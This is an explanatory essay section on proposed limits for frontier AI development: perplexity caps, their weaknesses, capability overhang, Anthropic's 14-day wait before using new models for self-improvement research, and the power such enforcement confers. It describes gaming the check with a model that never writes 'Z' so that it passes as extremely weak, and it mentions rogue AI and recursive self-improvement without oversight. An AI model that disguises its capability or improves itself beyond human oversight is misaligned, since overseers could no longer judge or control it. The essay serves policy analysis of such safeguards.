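OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training one very good predictor. If a model reads $N$ pieces of text and gives probability $p_i$ to the piece that actually comes next, its perplexity is

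$\exp\left(-\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. Because perplexity falls as models improve, a limit on capability would forbid developers from training models with a perplexity below a certain number. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss.

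Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss would have serious drawbacks. Loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns by trial and reward to write code or solve scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's data. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

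The longer record supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit slightly beyond GPT-4 would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Such a limit would matter more now, because pretraining has been improving quickly since GPT-5.3. It might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes has its own alignment problems.

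Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes as extremely weak. Auditors would notice this trick, but they would need to read training code and data to find subtler ones. It might be unclear whether some changes, such as a change in how the model splits text into pieces, counted as cheating.

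#### Progress that builds up behind a limit

While a limit is in force, developers can keep discovering better training methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang. Suppose a company's methods would have doubled its models' capability every two months. After six months under the limit, the company could break it and jump to about eight times the permitted level, as could someone who stole the methods.

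A perplexity limit that everybody obeyed would let slower developers catch up with the leader, making it less likely that one of them dominated. It would also give researchers time to improve monitoring before rogue AI became more capable. A secret violation could reverse both gains, because the violator would get ahead of rivals that kept to the limit, using a model that nobody had examined. Larsen and colleagues still think such a limit would be good on balance, with a reasonable third party to judge compliance. They would strongly prefer one that also restricted the development of better training methods.

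They also consider it plausible that pretraining is already good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a perplexity limit alone might do little to prevent an intelligence explosion.

#### Waiting before AI improves AI

Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. In his second essay, Amodei calls for laws with speed limits on self-improvement, along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

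The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait per model generation is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly is no substitute for stopping. He supposes that self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would add only 84 days. Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits would be great, and he believes safe development is possible.

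A waiting period can slow the growth of a lead without putting the most capable AI on the market, so it avoids the main drawback of Cotra's access rule. If only one company waits, its rivals gain 14 days on it each time. If all of them wait, they get time for safety work and their ranking stays the same. In either case the limit applies only to research, so during those 14 days a licensed developer could still have its new model trade, negotiate and buy data centres.

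A perplexity limit restricts how capable each copy of an AI is, but not how many copies a developer runs or what those copies buy. Obedient AIs at the permitted level could still take over a large part of the economy. A low enough limit, though, would leave more jobs that only people could do, and those people could refuse to cooperate.

Enforcing any of these limits would also give somebody power. According to Wheatley, Altman told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that people frightened of losing control of AI may want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety," and that this fear could put AI in too few hands. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he responded in September to calls to slow frontier AI development by warning against both loss of control and concentrated power, and by supporting safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards.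 A regulator with access to every laboratory's training runs could spot a developer pulling ahead of the others, but it could also tell a favoured developer what the others had discovered, or let that developer pass a threshold early.
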